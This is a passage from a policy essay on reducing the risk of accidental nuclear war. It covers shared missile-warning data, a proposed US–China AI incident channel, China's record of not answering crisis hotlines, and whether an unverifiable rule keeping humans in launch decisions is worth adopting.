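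Even a working centre might have given its users too little detail. Each side would have reported the time and place of a launch, the general type of missile, its direction to the nearest degree, the expected time and area of impact, and whether there was one object or several. Neither would have shared raw sensor data or stated its margin of error. Steinbruner considered this too crude for commanders. At a range of 8,000 km, a difference of one degree moves the landing point sideways by about 106 km, and a report of "several" objects would not distinguish two missiles from two hundred.

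Steinbruner thought that reassurance would be greatest if both countries received all the sensor data at the same moment and interpreted it with identical algorithms. But both countries would then have the same software faults, a drawback that looks more serious now that the algorithms may be machine-learned. Sharing the data and letting each side use its own software would be safer. Russian specialists wanted to begin by sharing detailed data on launches from a third country, such as Iran. That is a sensible start, though it would still reveal how well American satellites work.

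### Asking the other side during an alarm

When a warning looks doubtful, the quickest check might be to ask the supposed attacker. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create an AI incident channel that could carry such a question, but it is still mostly a plan. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would disclose.

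Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested some of the missing details. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then agree on a threshold for notifying each other and probably assign technical staff to handle it. Sisson thought that an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. According to The Straits Times, Jiang's proposed military hotline would let a government explain that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

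Suppose American software flags three apparent missile launches from China. At minute five, a duty officer could send a prepared text giving their time and place. A Chinese officer could acknowledge it at once, call the missile forces, and reply that there had been no launch, that a test was under way, or that China was still checking.

A bare denial would be weak evidence against an attack, because an attacker would send one too. A reply is useful evidence only if a peaceful state is more likely to send it than an attacker is. China could make its reply more useful by including facts that American sensors can check, for example that a single rocket left a particular test range at a stated time and should fall in a particular stretch of sea.

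Silence can also be evidence of an attack, and it is stronger evidence when the channel is reliable. If an attacker never replies and a peaceful state replies only 20 percent of the time, silence multiplies the odds of an attack by 1.25. If a peaceful state replies 99 percent of the time, silence multiplies them by 100, so a cut cable could cause serious alarm. The two countries would therefore need a second communication route and frequent tests.

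The channel might be most useful to a state that has raised its own alert by mistake. In June 1980, the United States could have told Moscow that a computer fault had sent its bomber crews to their aircraft and that the crews were shutting down the engines. Soviet intelligence might have been able to confirm the shutdown, and the United States would not have had to disclose which part had failed.

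### Why calls to Beijing have gone unanswered

The existing US–China defence hotline is far too slow to use during a missile warning. Under a 2008 agreement, one capital requests a call or videoconference and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). Officials may talk sooner, but an order to launch under attack would have to be given within 15 minutes of an intercontinental glider's launch to be useful.

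The table lists American attempts to reach China through various channels. The 2009 case comes from Fortune, and the others come from *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026).

| Year | What had happened | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by accident | Jiang Zemin refused Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided | The foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the ambassador |
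| 2009 | Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship | The phone "just rang"; officials talked about 24 hours later |
| 2020 | China feared an American attack before the US election | The call succeeded |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan | Two senior American defence officials could not reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | The defence minister refused the call |

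The problem with the Pentagon's hotline with China is how Chinese staff respond, not the equipment. David Sedney, who negotiated the hotline for the Pentagon, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune, that they answered test calls and holiday greetings. He said that if he raised anything sensitive, they told him they would check with their leaders, and nothing happened.

Freeman and McFarland give several reasons why China may not answer a hotline during a crisis. Chinese leaders think that a hotline encourages the United States to take risks near China, much as a seatbelt might embolden a speeding driver. Some Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to gain an advantage, which they would lose by offering quick reassurance. And junior officials who speak to a foreign government before the leadership has agreed on a position can face accusations of foreign influence.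 The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* adds that China's intelligence agencies are fragmented and that subordinates avoid giving their superiors bad news. It advises Americans not to treat an unanswered early message as hostile.

The successful call in 2020 is a reason for some hope. Freeman and McFarland suggest that China welcomed the call because it thought American military action might be imminent. A suspected missile attack is more like that case than the balloon incident, since Chinese leaders would urgently want to correct a mistake that might get them bombed. But in 2020, unofficial contacts had already told the Pentagon about China's fears, and nobody needed a reply within ten minutes.

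Christian Ruhl, a global-risk specialist whom Freeman and McFarland cite, proposes a text-only hotline on which an official could acknowledge a message without formally replying. This would be useful in a false alarm, because a junior officer could confirm receipt without committing the government to anything. The first American–Soviet hotline also carried text, which gave leaders time to read before they answered.

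A permanently staffed office would help too. The 1987 *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* created one in Washington and one in Moscow, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. The centres are a good model for routine messages, though staff at a Chinese centre would still need permission from senior leaders to answer a serious question.

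### What a state gains by controlling its own weapons

States would be more likely to accept weak checks if they had their own reasons to follow the rule. In the earlier example, the radar repeats 10 percent of the satellites' false warnings, and a machine that fires on double warnings starts 100 mistaken wars in ten million days. The table shows how many mistaken wars two rivals would start between them, assuming that people would catch 95 percent of those false double warnings and, for simplicity, that the rivals' errors are independent.

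| | Rival keeps people in control | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps people in control | 10 | 105 |
| State automates | 105 | 200 |

A state benefits from keeping people in control of launch decisions even if its rival does not, because it avoids 95 mistaken wars either way. A treaty on human control is therefore useful mainly for influencing the rival's choice. Missile limits are different, because a state that disarms alone may end up weaker than its rival.

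Each state also has a reason to help its rival avoid mistakes. Steinbruner argues that Russia and the United States must each be certain, for their own safety, that a false alarm can't trigger the other's forces. Sharing methods for testing warning software would serve that purpose without revealing the software itself.

The calculation leaves out deterrence, and a frightened leadership may reject it for that reason. Leaders who expect an enemy to kill them before they can give an order may think that automatic retaliation would prevent the attack. It would have to prevent more than 95 enemy attacks in the example's ten million days to outweigh the 95 extra mistaken wars. If the satellite and radar errors were unrelated, a slight deterrent effect would be enough. Nobody can measure which case is closer to the truth, so leaders can choose the figure that suits them. Better bunkers, more designated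 successors and fewer enemy missiles within a few minutes' flight of the capital would probably do more to change their minds than an inspection clause.

Secrecy limits what a state could gain by cheating. Automatic retaliation deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so a state that cheated to strengthen deterrence would have to reveal its own violation. A hidden system could still reassure the state's own leaders, as Perimeter did, or save a few minutes in a real attack.

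Some states may accept the rule but refuse to provide the evidence. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University, quoted by Freeman and McFarland, says Beijing puts its ability to retaliate and a high level of secrecy ahead of reassurance and risk reduction. Consistent with this, neither government has offered a way to check the November 2026 understanding about human involvement, although AsiaOne reports that Bessent insists competition over AI has no bearing on it.

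### Is an uncheckable rule worth having?

Sceptics can point to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned germ weapons without providing for inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret programme for years. Governments can also end voluntary exchanges of information whenever they choose. War on the Rocks reports that in 2023 Russia stopped supplying data about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. A promise might even do harm if a rival believed it and dropped its own precautions.

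The germ-weapons case is a serious warning, but the incentives to cheat were different. A secret stock of germ weapons gives a state an option that it would lack if it complied, whereas hiding an automatic launch system mostly adds another way to start a war by accident.

A rule can also affect behavior inside a country in ways that foreign inspectors don't see. Once the rule is in a contract, a company that delivers software with a link to the launch system hasn't fulfilled that contract. Instructors can teach officers that a warning is not an order. In the United States, members of Congress can ask the Pentagon how it meets the statutory requirement of "positive human actions". Building a forbidden system would take programmers, technicians and commanders, any of whom might object or reveal it. These pressures are much weaker in a state without independent courts or a free press, so the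 rule would constrain some states more than others, though the state it constrained most would also be the least likely to launch by mistake.

War on the Rocks suggests that shared expectations may also give states early warning of trouble when another state departs from them. For example, a rival that suddenly refused to send launch notices would deserve closer attention even if nobody could prove that it had changed its software.

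A rule keeping launch decisions under human control can therefore be worth adopting even if compliance can't be checked, because some of its benefit doesn't depend on the other side obeying it. But no government should give up its ability to survive an attack, or shorten its own checks on warnings, because a rival has signed.

In the declaration they issued in Shenzhen in November 2026, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), the United States, Russia and China promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but did not mention AI or verification. They could use this dialogue to extend the 1971 duty of notification to false warnings produced by software, which would not require inspecting anyone's computer rooms. The dialogue could also bring China into the 1971 agreement, which it never signed.
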